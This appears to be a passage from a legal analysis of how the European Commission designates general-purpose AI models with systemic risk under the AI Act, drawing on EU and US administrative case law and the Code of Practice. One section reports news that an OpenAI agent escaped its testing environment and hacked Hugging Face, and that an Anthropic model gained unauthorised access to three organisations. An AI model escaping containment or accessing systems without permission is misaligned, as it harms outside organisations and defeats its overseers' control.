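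They are right about the procedure, and the Commission's self-limitation does not prevent it from openly changing its policy for the future. But they propose that the Commission designate ESM3 first and revise the Guidelines "soon after". That is the wrong order, because under *CIRFS* the Commission may not change a general policy through an individual decision. If the Commission revised the Guidelines first, it would have much less to explain when it designated ESM3.

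The Commission can revise how its guidelines interpret "significant generality", but the courts would still decide whether a model limited to proteins has it under the Act. A test based on a single field might also cover models for weather or chemistry that the Commission did not want to regulate.

The revision could also affect companies that the Commission never intended to designate. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties under the Act, such as keeping technical documentation. A company that had stayed outside those duties because of paragraph 17 could reasonably ask for time to adjust, and it would have a good defence against a fine for the earlier period. It would have a weaker claim to stay outside permanently, because the Commission warned in paragraph 16 that its approach might change.

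### A frontier model below the compute threshold

Suppose a provider trains a language model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model matches the leading models' scores on the main benchmarks. The provider does not notify the Commission, because training took less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission then designates the model under Annex XIII.

The provider would rely on the Commission's FAQ, where the Commission says it does not expect a provider below the threshold to notify its model or comply with the extra duties. The provider might add that the legislature chose 10^25 FLOP to give companies a clear line, and that the Commission should not penalise a developer for achieving more with less compute.

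This argument would probably fail. The FAQ made an exception for models that the Commission designates, so any assurance it gave was conditional. The Act doesn't presume that a model below 10^25 FLOP lacks high-impact capabilities. This model matches the leading models on benchmarks, which are among the Annex XIII criteria.

The provider would do better to challenge the evidence. Developers can train a model to do well on particular tests, so models with equal scores may differ in capability. The Commission would need to explain why it chose those benchmarks, and why the results outweighed any criteria that weighed against designation, such as a small number of users.

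An equal treatment argument could also help the provider if the Commission had not designated a rival's model with similar scores and compute. The provider could avoid ByteDance's mistake by comparing language models tested on the same benchmarks. But the Commission might not have examined the rival's model yet, and a regulator has to examine some models before others. The provider would have a stronger case if the Commission had examined both models and given no good reason for designating only one.

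Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes uncertainty about AI part of the law instead of resolving it, because the concept of systemic risk is so open-ended. A provider could use this to argue that Annex XIII breaches legal certainty. After Zalando's defeat, the provider could not win merely by showing that the Commission might have explained the rules better. But Zalando knew that the threshold was 45 million users, while Annex XIII gives no comparable figure for capabilities, so the provider's argument would be somewhat stronger than Zalando's, though still difficult.

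The result could be quite different if the Commission tried to backdate the extra duties. It might argue that the model had high-impact capabilities from the start and that the provider should have notified the Commission. The Act's wording supports that argument, but a provider that had relied on the FAQ should be able to resist a fine for the period before the designation.

The provider should also check its arithmetic. The Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error, so if the estimate is 8 × 10^24, the true total could be about 1.1 × 10^25. If the provider discovered this later, it would have to notify the Commission of the model. It would have a good defence against a fine for being late, because it had followed the Commission's method in good faith.

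### When guidance does the work of a delegated act

The provider might also argue that the Commission had in effect lowered the compute threshold, or replaced it with a benchmark score, without adopting a delegated act. Meta and TikTok won with a similar argument in September 2025.

The DSA requires very large platforms to pay an annual supervision fee in proportion to their number of users. Platforms counted their users in different ways, and some kept their figures confidential, so the Commission made its own estimates using data from the firms SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached an explanation of its method to each fee decision, and argued that it was merely telling providers how it had processed the data.

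In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the EU General Court annulled the Commission's fee decisions. The court accepted that the Commission had good reason to use one method for everyone, since this served transparency and equal treatment. But the DSA required the Commission to lay down the detailed method for setting fees in a delegated act. The Commission must consult experts from the Member States before adopting a delegated act, and Parliament and the Council can object to it afterwards. The Commission could not avoid that scrutiny by attaching the method to individual decisions.

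Zalando lost its argument about a missing delegated act because the DSA allowed, but did not require, the Commission to adopt one on counting users for designation. The AI Act falls somewhere between allowing and requiring delegated acts. Under Article 51(3), quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks, but only "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art.

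If the Commission designates one model after weighing its benchmark results with the other criteria, the objection is weak, because the Act expressly allows such decisions. The objection would be much stronger if the Commission announced in its Guidelines that it would designate every model above a certain score. That would work like a new threshold, and a provider could argue that it belonged in a delegated act. The Commission can probably still publish scores above which it will look more closely at a model, as FSOC did with its screening figures, as long as those scores don't determine whether it designates the model.

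The objection would not help EvolutionaryScale much if the Commission rewrote paragraph 17. Articles 51 and 52 let the Commission adopt delegated acts on the thresholds, the benchmarks and Annex XIII, but not on the definition of a general-purpose model. The Commission would therefore not be avoiding a delegated act by reinterpreting that definition, although its new reading might still be wrong.

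### Designation after a successful rebuttal

Suppose a provider notifies the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and persuades it that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. A year later, the Commission designates the same model under Annex XIII.

This provider has the strongest claim to a legitimate expectation, because it holds an individual decision from the competent authority. It also had to meet a high standard to get that decision. The Commission's Guidelines require arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption that the provider's model has high-impact capabilities. The AI Act does not use the word "manifestly" here, but the DMA uses the phrase "manifestly call into question" for a company's arguments against the presumption that it is a gatekeeper.

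In *Bytedance*, the General Court took this to mean that the arguments must call the presumption into question "with a high degree of plausibility", so mere doubts are not enough. ByteDance appealed, and in October 2026 Advocate General Biondi proposed that the Court of Justice dismiss the appeal on the points it had asked him to consider. He would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling" and have no easily identifiable weaknesses, according to *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026). The opinion does not bind the Court of Justice, and neither the opinion nor the General Court's judgment interprets the AI Act. The Commission will probably still cite both if a provider challenges the standard in the Guidelines.

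The Commission could answer that it had accepted only that the presumption no longer held, and had not promised that the model would stay outside the systemic-risk class. The DMA gives this reply some support, because under that law good arguments against the presumption lead to a market investigation before the Commission decides whether to designate the company. Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service escaped designation this way, as Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* recounts, though the browser maker Opera has gone to court to challenge the outcome for Microsoft. The AI Act has no such second stage, so the Commission may know less about a model when it accepts a rebuttal. The Commission also expressly reserved the right to designate such a model later.

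The result should depend on what has changed. If the model has gained millions of users, the Commission can argue that the model now has a much greater impact, which the earlier decision did not address. The provider would then have to argue that wide use is not enough for designation, which the Act leaves unclear. The Commission would also have a good case if the provider had withheld information or if new tools had revealed previously unknown capabilities.

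If the facts have not changed, a provider that challenges the designation should usually win. The Commission would have to find that a model has capabilities equivalent to high-impact ones after accepting that it lacks them. In the TikTok fee case, the General Court held that the number of active users must mean the same thing for designation and for fees, because the legislature had not clearly provided otherwise. A provider could make the same argument about high-impact capabilities. Waiting would not help the Commission either, since an unchanged model normally falls further behind the leading ones. Even with a general reservation in the Guidelines, the Commission must give reasons for a reversal, as its defeat over Icap's fine shows.

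*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the Commission's procedural rules for fines. Under it, the Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed, for example if its information was incomplete or misleading, or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. The regulation doesn't govern designation, and its list is not exhaustive. But a provider could cite it as evidence of what the Commission considers a good reason to return to a closed case.

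Even if the designation is lawful, the provider may be able to claim more time to comply. The extra duties start at once, whereas ChatGPT's provider got four months to comply with its duties under the DSA. A company that had organised its work around an accepted rebuttal could cite *Forum 187* to request a transition period.

### What officials say in compliance dialogues

A provider may also want to rely on what AI Office staff have told it in the technical compliance dialogues. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission writes that it will continue, and perhaps intensify, these dialogues now that it can also impose fines.

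Statements in these dialogues could in principle create a legitimate expectation, since the AI Office is part of the Commission and supervises these models. But most will concern how a provider should assess and reduce risks, not whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk class. An official's comment that a safety test looks adequate, for example, says nothing about designation. Even a statement that the AI Office has no plans to designate a model describes only the Office's present intentions.

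The provider would have a much stronger claim if it had described a particular model accurately and in full, and the AI Office had confirmed in writing that the model did not meet the Annex XIII criteria. That assurance would apply only to the model as described. If the provider later added tools that let the model act more autonomously, the Commission could fairly say that it had never assessed that version.

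A provider may also have trouble proving what was said in its meetings with the Commission. ByteDance had at least four meetings with the Commission before it notified TikTok under the DMA, and another shortly before its designation. It later complained that it had not been able to comment on how the Commission interpreted part of the DMA. The General Court rejected the complaint because ByteDance's own minutes of the last meeting showed that the two sides had discussed the point. A provider should therefore keep careful minutes, and preferably send them to the AI Office and ask it to correct any mistakes. It can't count on getting the officials' notes later, since the procedural rules on fines, for example, exclude the Commission's internal documents from a provider's right to see the file.

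An informal statement is more likely to protect a provider from a fine than from designation. If the AI Office had told a provider that it did not need to notify its model, the Commission would struggle to justify fining the provider for following that advice. But the Commission could still designate the model and require the provider to comply from then on.

### What the Commission could do after losing

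A provider that sues must normally comply with its new duties while the case is pending. ByteDance asked for interim measures, but the General Court refused in February 2024 and dismissed its action in July. The court handled that case quickly at ByteDance's request, but Amazon waited more than two and a half years for a judgment on its designation.

If the provider wins, the Commission can appeal on points of law. If the Commission lost because it gave inadequate reasons, it can also adopt a new decision with better reasons, as it did with Printeos. That decision reimposed the same fine for the same past conduct, whereas a new Annex XIII designation would impose duties only for the future, and by then the provider might have replaced the model.

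The General Court can annul a decision but keep it in force temporarily. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the General Court kept the fee decisions for Meta and TikTok in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final. This gave the Commission time to adopt a delegated act and new decisions. The court had found no error affecting the companies' obligation to pay, and a Commission spokesperson called the change a "purely formal correction", according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. A court might likewise keep a designation in force if the Commission had chosen the wrong kind of legal act, but it would have much less reason to do so if the Commission had failed to show that the model met the test.

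Correcting the form may not end the dispute. *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (MLex, March 2026) reports that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat had brought actions over the fees, objecting to the user metrics among other things.

If the Commission lost for lack of evidence, it could use its powers to evaluate general-purpose models before trying again. For example, the July 2026 regulation allows it to ask for access to a model's weights and source code. These powers would not help it with ESM3 if a court had held that the model was not general-purpose, because they cover only general-purpose models.

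In that case, only Parliament and the Council could make it possible to designate ESM3. Qureshi and colleagues suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, whether or not it is general-purpose, though they accept that this would take a long time. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods and software with both civilian and military uses. Those controls would not stop someone inside the EU from misusing a model.

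## Does the Code of Practice limit the Commission's power to designate?

The Guidelines contain little on designation that a provider could hold the Commission to, so a provider might turn to the Code of Practice. The Code covers systemic risk in much more detail, but the Commission did not write it. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted it over three rounds of consultation. According to the European Commission, more than 1,400 participants took part and sent in over 1,600 written submissions. The experts finished on 10 July 2025, after the AI Act's deadline of 2 May and about three weeks before the duties for providers began to apply.

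The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

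Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to PPC Land. He objected that the Code would constrain companies too much, but a provider resisting designation would have to argue that it also constrains the Commission.

### What the Code is about

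The Code probably does little to limit the Commission's power to designate, mainly because it describes how providers can meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models are in the systemic-risk class. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that the chapter is "only relevant" for providers of models with systemic risk, so it applies only after a model has been classified.

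The Commission divided the work this way on purpose. When the Code came out, the Commission said its forthcoming Guidelines would clarify when a model has systemic risk. In a note added to the second draft in December 2024, the AI Office had already suggested that its own guidelines might be a better place for passages on what systemic risk means.

The promises in the AI Code also come from the companies that sign it, whereas the code in *WWF UK* set out what the Commission itself would do. The Commission promises the signatories almost nothing in return, so a provider seeking to bind the Commission has to look at what it has said and done about the Code.

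### The Commission's endorsement

On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports. The AI Board, which represents the Member States, made its own assessment and agreed. Because the opinion is the Commission's own act, it is a much better basis for a self-limitation argument than the Code itself.

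Suppose a signatory tests its model exactly as the Code describes, and the Commission then fines it on the ground that Article 55 required a different kind of test. The signatory could quote the Commission's opinion and ask why a method that was adequate in general was inadequate in its case. The Commission would need a good answer, perhaps that the company had applied the method badly or that the method had become outdated. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission noted in its opinion that the Code remained subject to monitoring and possible adaptation.

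A provider cannot use the Commission's opinion on the Code to argue against designation. The Act required the Commission to assess only whether the Code covered the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, so the Commission had no reason to take a position on which models have systemic risk. If a provider already follows the Code when it is designated, though, it will find its extra duties easier to meet.

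### Does the list of four risks exclude others?

The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over a model; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Suppose the Commission designates a model mainly because so many banks depend on it that a fault could disrupt payments across the EU. The provider could object that the experts who wrote the Code settled on four systemic risks, that the Commission endorsed their work, and that disruption to payments is not one of the four.

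This objection has some support in the Act. Under Article 56(2), codes should cover "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level". The provider could therefore argue that the legislature wanted codes to help define systemic risk, and that the Commission should act consistently with a definition it has approved.

But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess the four listed risks and also look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a separate appendix with broader types of risk, including risks to public health, public security, fundamental rights and society. Its examples include major accidents, harm to democratic processes and threats to critical sectors. The last would probably cover the banks, so the Commission could designate the model on this ground without contradicting the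 Code.

Annex XIII also contains no list of risks, so the Commission does not have to match a designation to one of the Code's categories.

The list may be more useful to the Commission than to providers. If the Commission designated the protein model ESM3, for example, it could point out that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess biological threats. That would not settle whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model.

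### A promise to focus on adherence

In paragraph 94 of the Guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that if providers adhere to the Code, it "will focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence". Other providers must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code. The Commission warns in paragraph 95 that these providers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Under paragraph 96, it may reduce a fine if the provider has implemented commitments in the Code.

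The Commission used "will" in paragraph 94 but only "may" in paragraph 96, so a signatory has a stronger claim to a narrower investigation than to a lower fine. Even the first claim is limited, because the Commission can focus on adherence and still look at other things. And paragraph 94 concerns enforcement, which does not appear to include designation.

Paragraph 95 could still affect designation indirectly. If the Commission asks non-signatories more questions, it is more likely to find evidence that one of their models belongs in the systemic-risk class. A company designated this way might complain of unequal treatment. The Commission would reply with the reason it gives in paragraph 95, that it knows less about companies outside the Code. A court would probably accept that as a reason for asking more questions, but it would not justify the designation itself. Refusing to sign is not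 among the Annex XIII criteria, and the Commission could hardly penalise a company for declining to join a voluntary code.

The Commission was less careful in what it promised signatories for the first year. In its General FAQ, it wrote that it would "not necessarily" consider signatories to have broken their commitments if they did not implement everything at once. In its questions and answers on the final Code, it wrote that it would not consider them to have broken their commitments and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". A signatory accused of falling short in that year would quote the second version. The Commission could answer that the law on legitimate expectations requires consistent assurances, and that its own were not consistent. Either way, a signatory can't rely on the second version for anything it did from 2 August 2026, when that text says full enforcement begins.

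### Two signatories receive questions

The AI Office has since sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most prominent signatories. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

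A company that signs the Code can therefore still face formal questions, even within months of the Commission gaining its enforcement powers. But the subjects of the requests are compatible with paragraph 94. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said they included security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used, which all bear on how a provider manages systemic risk. The AI Office could be checking both adherence to the Code and compliance with the Act.

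Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. One difficulty is whether it applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. That dispute is about the scope of the providers' duties and has little bearing on designation, because both companies' leading models are almost certainly above 10^25 FLOP and so already presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

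### Volunteering for the safety chapter

A provider can sign the safety and security chapter even if none of its models is in the systemic-risk class. Article 56(7) of the Act allows this, and paragraph 97 of the Guidelines repeats it. The European Commission expects such a provider to specify which of its models "that do not pose systemic risk" it will apply the chapter to.

Suppose a provider signs on these terms and names a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission later designates that model. The provider would almost certainly fail if it argued that the Commission had accepted its description of the model as one without systemic risk. The provider wrote that description, and the Commission does not give a precise assurance that a form's contents are correct by receiving it.

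The provider could argue instead that designation is disproportionate because the provider already does everything designation would require. EU law forbids measures that go further than necessary, but the Commission could reasonably conclude that a voluntary commitment is no substitute for designation. A signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, whereas a designated provider must comply until the Commission lifts the designation. The Commission can also fine a designated provider for breaching Article 55, which does not apply to an undesignated signatory.

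The Commission should not be able to treat the signature as an admission that the provider's model has systemic risk, because Article 56(7) expressly lets providers of models "not presenting systemic risks" join the full code. Following the chapter may matter more than signing, because it means testing the model for dangerous capabilities, and evaluations are among the Annex XIII criteria. A volunteer may therefore produce the evidence that leads to its designation. It would also find it harder to ask for time to adjust, because it would already be following the chapter.

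### Is the Code part of EU law?

Following the Code is a way for a company to demonstrate compliance, but it does not create a presumption of conformity, as commentators sometimes write. Such a presumption would mean that the authorities must treat the company as complying unless they can show otherwise. In paragraph 100 of the Guidelines, the European Commission explains that only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create that presumption. The Commission can still find that a signatory of the Code has broken the Act.

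Paragraph 100 also describes the Code as a temporary tool until such standards exist, but the Code may remain in use for some time. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to require the Commission to request certain standards "without undue delay". That duty applies to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, and not to those for general-purpose models.

The mistake about the presumption also affects an argument about the Code's legal status. In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), an article on the third draft, the legal scholar Martin Ebers predicted that the Court of Justice would treat the Code as "part of EU law", as it has treated harmonised standards. He expected the Commission to adopt the Code by implementing act and thought it would then carry a presumption of conformity.

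Ebers argued that a text with such effects had to respect the rule of law, and that the draft Code didn't. He was criticizing the Code, not trying to give it more authority. The Act lays down hardly any procedure for drafting it, and he thought the draft created new duties, such as having outside evaluators assess the riskiest models before release. The European Commission, by contrast, says the final Code "does not impose obligations" and does not extend existing ones.

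The Commission published its adequacy opinion instead of an implementing act, so the Code took effect by a different route from the one Ebers described. His conclusion could still be right for another reason. Under the Act, a provider can demonstrate compliance by adhering to a code only if that code has passed the assessment. The assessment therefore gives the Code a legal effect, which arguably makes it part of EU law even without a presumption.

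This version is also open to reasonable objections. The effect is modest, because it concerns only how a company can prove compliance, and only if the company has chosen to sign. It is also unclear whose law the Code would be. Independent experts wrote it, companies commented on successive drafts and negotiated with the experts, and the Commission and the Board endorsed the result. The origin of a harmonised standard is clearer, because the Commission requests it.

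Lawyers already interpret the Code much as they would legislation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for managing risk using its wording, context and purpose, as well as general principles of EU law, including proportionality. This is weak evidence of the Code's status, since lawyers read contracts in a similar way.

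If the Code is part of EU law, the Court of Justice could interpret it authoritatively. That would help a signatory facing a fine, but it would help a provider facing designation very little, because the Code would still be about Articles 53 and 55.

### After the July 2026 amendment

The July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The Act had never explained "general validity", and on one reading every provider would have had to use the Code to show compliance. Companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, no longer face that possibility.

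The amendment also changed who assesses a code. The AI Office and the Board used to do so together, but under the new Article 56(6) the Commission does, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion. A provider that relies on a future assessment will therefore find it a little easier to attribute it to the Commission.

Article 56(9), which remains in force according to the European Union's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, lets the Commission adopt common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act if a code turns out to be inadequate. These rules would bind signatories and non-signatories alike and could cover the identification of systemic risks.

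Even common rules could not narrow the Commission's power to designate, because the Commission would adopt them through an implementing act. As Verfassungsblog points out, an implementing act cannot amend or supplement the legislation it implements, including Annex XIII.

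## Should designation guidance be kept vague?

The Commission has published so little on designation that a provider can hold it to almost nothing. A cautious government lawyer might approve, because FSOC lost to MetLife over definite statements in its guidance and later dropped some of its commitments, while the FDA won *White Lion* largely because it had hedged. A regulator has some good reasons to stay vague about the test for designation, at least in the first years, but hardly any to stay vague about the procedure.

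### The case for vagueness

AI capabilities change quickly, so every serious developer's models may be able to answer test questions that only the leading models could answer a year earlier. The Commission measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models of the day, so a fixed score in its guidance would soon stop matching the legal test. The Commission would then have to apply the outdated score or explain in each case why it had not.

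Precise criteria are also easier to game. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact because of its reach once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a provider close to that number might sell through resellers and let them register the customers. A provider that knew which benchmarks the Commission used might submit a version for testing that lacked the skills those benchmarks measure.

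Companies can sometimes avoid designation by becoming less dangerous. After the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated GE Capital, the company sold most of its lending business, and the council lifted the designation in 2016. Staying below a threshold makes a company less dangerous if the threshold measures the danger itself, but training compute and benchmark scores are only proxies. A developer can stay under 10^25 FLOP by distilling a larger model without giving up much capability. The risk that companies will game a published threshold is therefore a better argument for vagueness in AI than in banking.

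Each specific promise also gives a company something to sue over. In the United States, it can even allow a court to review a decision that it otherwise could not. Magill (2009), in *Agency Self-Regulation*, describes a 2001 case in which the Interior Department had refused to recognize a group as an Indian tribe. Judge Richard Posner wrote that courts would not normally review such a decision. But the Department had published regulations listing its criteria, so the group could ask a court to check whether the Department had applied them properly.

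This argument is weaker in the EU, where a provider can challenge its designation whether or not the Commission has published guidance. Specific guidance would give the provider another argument to use in that challenge.

### The reasons have to go somewhere

The Commission must give reasons for an individual decision and treat comparable cases alike, and a US agency must not act arbitrarily. These duties apply with or without guidance, so a regulator that leaves its method out of the guidance has to explain the method in each decision.

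Suppose the Commission's guidance said it would normally regard a model as equivalent to the leading ones if the model scored within a stated margin of them on a named set of evaluations. To designate a model, the Commission could then report the results, cite the guidance and answer the provider's arguments about its own case. Under the present Guidelines, it would also have to explain why it chose those evaluations, how close a model has to come, and why strong results outweighed, say, a small number of users. The provider could challenge any of these steps, and the Commission would have to repeat them consistently for the next model. The Commission's defeat over Icap's fine shows that EU courts expect fuller reasons when the governing text leaves broad discretion.

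Even if the guidance is vague, lawyers will compare the decisions after three or four designations and work out what the Commission cares about. By then the Commission will have made its policy one company at a time, without consulting anyone else, and the first company could not have known the policy in advance. That is particularly hard on a provider whose extra duties start at once.

The legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow compared the costs of the two approaches in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In his terms, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. With a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court or official decides much of this afterwards. A rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time somebody has to apply it or predict how officials will apply it. Rules therefore make sense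 when similar situations come up often, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

Designations are rare. FSOC made four in 2013 and 2014, and the Commission appears to have made none under Annex XIII. Under Kaplow's analysis, this rarity favours a standard. But he also counted the costs to everyone who has to work out how the law applies to them. Any developer with a model between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP may need advice about a designation that never comes, and such developers will far outnumber designations. Kaplow also distinguished precision from simplicity. A rule can be detailed and have exceptions, so a regulator can settle a good deal in advance without making the rule crude.

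In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, accepted that government cannot work without discretion, but thought officials had far more of it than they needed. He wanted them to confine their discretion by setting limits to it, and to structure how they used it within those limits by publishing their policies, findings, reasons and precedents. He thought an agency should start with standards and make them more definite as it learned from experience, so he didn't expect it to write detailed rules on its first day.

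The Commission can fairly defend its five thin paragraphs on Davis's terms, since it wrote them before it had designated anything. That defence will weaken as the Commission makes more decisions. But Davis did more than advise agencies to limit their discretion. Magill notes that he was one of the two writers most closely associated with the view that the law should *require* them to do so when a statute is vague. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to let an agency save an unconstitutionally vague statute by limiting its own discretion.

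### Why agencies bind themselves anyway

Agencies often limit their discretion when nothing requires them to. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department have published guidelines on how they assess mergers. The Federal Communications Commission, which reviews some mergers because it must approve transfers of broadcast licences, had not done so when Magill wrote. She argues that such differences deserve more study than they get, because an agency's choice to limit its own discretion reveals something about what it wants.

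One of her explanations is that written criteria help an agency's leaders control their staff. The leaders can't make every decision, and their staff may have different priorities or know more about a case. Written criteria make staff more likely to decide as the leaders would have. This matters for designation even though the Commission will make few such decisions, because AI Office staff choose which models to examine closely and draft the analysis.

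An agency may also want outsiders to rely on what it says. A developer that trusts the Commission to follow a published method can plan its safety work around that method, and may be readier to share test results. But the agency can break its promise later. Magill points out that the Accardi doctrine lets somebody else enforce such a promise. By putting a commitment in a legislative rule, an agency chooses to let courts hold it to that commitment. The resulting litigation risk worries government lawyers, but it also makes the promise more believable. Ordinary guidance is less useful for this purpose, because nobody can be sure in advance whether a court will enforce it.

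Officials may also want to make their policy last, but their ability to do so is limited. FSOC's 2019 rule on public comment did not stop its new leaders from loosening the designation guidance in 2023, though they had to consult the public first.

Magill acknowledges that publishing a policy has drawbacks. An agency needs information to write a good one, and publication draws the attention of people who may object. An agency that is still undecided may do better to wait. The Commission could have given that reason for waiting on capabilities in July 2025, but it could hardly give it for leaving open whether a provider would see a draft decision, since it had already promised to show one to providers trying to rebut the presumption.

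### What officials do with guidance

Some people defend vague guidance because they think officials turn anything more definite into a rigid rule. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Parrillo tested that claim by interviewing 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, most of them for 60 to 90 minutes. About a quarter worked for federal agencies, nearly half worked for industry, and most of the rest worked for campaign groups and unions. Of the 100 people outside government, 58 were former agency officials. The interviews covered eight fields of regulation, and nearly half of the interviewees were experts on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the FDA.

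He found them by asking well-connected people for names, then asking those people for more names. The interviews had no fixed questions. This is a good way to learn how officials and companies behave when no documents record it, but it can't show how often they behave that way.

Parrillo concluded that companies often have little practical choice but to follow guidance, and that agencies are sometimes inflexible when a company asks for an exception. He seldom found bad faith behind this inflexibility. Much of the pressure on officials came from the companies themselves. Adam Kushner, a former director of civil enforcement at the EPA, said he used to tell companies that even if they thought the agency's penalty policy was arbitrary, it was "equal arbitrariness" for everyone. A lawyer who headed a large firm's FDA practice said that clients complained far more often about reviewers who ignored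 guidance than about reviewers who followed it too closely. Companies mostly wanted an answer they could base investments on and assurance that their competitors had received the same one.

Campaign groups, journalists and members of Congress also discouraged exceptions, because an exception for one company can look like a favour. Officials also feared that granting one exception would lead other companies to ask for their own. A former manager at the agency that runs Medicare said "there are no secrets", so officials there thought it fairest to refuse everybody. A former senior EPA official described colleagues who might tell a company that it was right but that they could not help.

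These pressures would not go away if the guidance were vaguer. Rival companies would still compare their treatment, and staff would still want a rule they could defend. If the published guidance doesn't contain one, they may write their own in private. The FDA's internal "fatal flaw" memorandum, written while the agency had millions of e-cigarette products to review, is at least a warning of how this can happen.

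Vague guidance can also slow a regulator down. The Clean Water Act requires permits for discharges into the "waters of the United States", a phrase that a divided Supreme Court made even less certain in 2006. Guidance that the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers issued the following year left them discretion over whether the Act covered large categories of property, but staff had to examine the facts of each site. Parrillo quotes a 2008 email in which the EPA's director of water enforcement wrote that the agency lacked "sufficient resources" to do this, which reduced oversight and encouraged violations.

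Parrillo's preferred remedy is "principled flexibility", in which an agency grants exceptions but explains each one in writing, makes the explanation available and applies the same reasoning to later similar cases. This takes staff time and usually a senior official's approval, so overworked agencies struggle to do it. The AI Office should find it easier than the EPA, since it supervises relatively few companies. The extra work would also be small, because the Commission already has to justify departures from its guidelines.

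### The American trap

A US agency may break the law by giving companies the definite answers they want. Under the binding-norm test, which the FDA failed in *NicQuid*, a court can strike down guidance as a legislative rule made without public comment.

The standard case is the D.C. Circuit's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), which concerned aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces in corn. The FDA had told producers that it would not prosecute over shipments containing 20 parts per billion or less. Consumer groups objected that it had set this "action level" without consulting the public. The court asked whether the statement immediately imposed rights or obligations, rather than announcing what the agency might do in future, and whether it "genuinely leaves the agency and its decisionmakers free to exercise discretion". The FDA lost on both questions, partly because its own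 wording suggested that the levels had a present effect and were binding. The court held that they were legislative rules and that the FDA had made them unlawfully.

The action levels were mainly a promise of leniency, and the companies that benefited had no reason to complain. So a regulator can't assume that a commitment is safe from challenge just because it favours regulated companies. If FSOC had promised, without public comment, never to designate a company below a certain size, a consumer group might have raised the same objection, if it could show that the promise harmed it enough to give it a right to sue.

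Judge Kenneth Starr, who dissented in part, proposed a simpler test based on what the agency had to prove when it took a producer to court. If the agency still had to show that the corn was adulterated, and could not just point to the action level, the level did not have the force of law. However, this test does not account for how strongly a published figure can influence producers who never go to court.

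According to Open Casebook's *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young*, the FDA responded in 1990 by recasting the action levels as guidelines for prosecutors that bound neither the agency nor industry. Producers still had a practical reason to stay below 20 parts per billion, but they now had a much weaker claim if the FDA prosecuted them over contamination below that level.

The EPA fell into the trap over monitoring of air pollution. A rule it made in 1992 required states to include periodic monitoring in a factory's or power station's permit if the relevant emission standard had none. In 1998 it published 19 pages of guidance on its website, telling states to check whether the monitoring in most existing standards was good enough and to add more if it was not. A single added test of a smokestack could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

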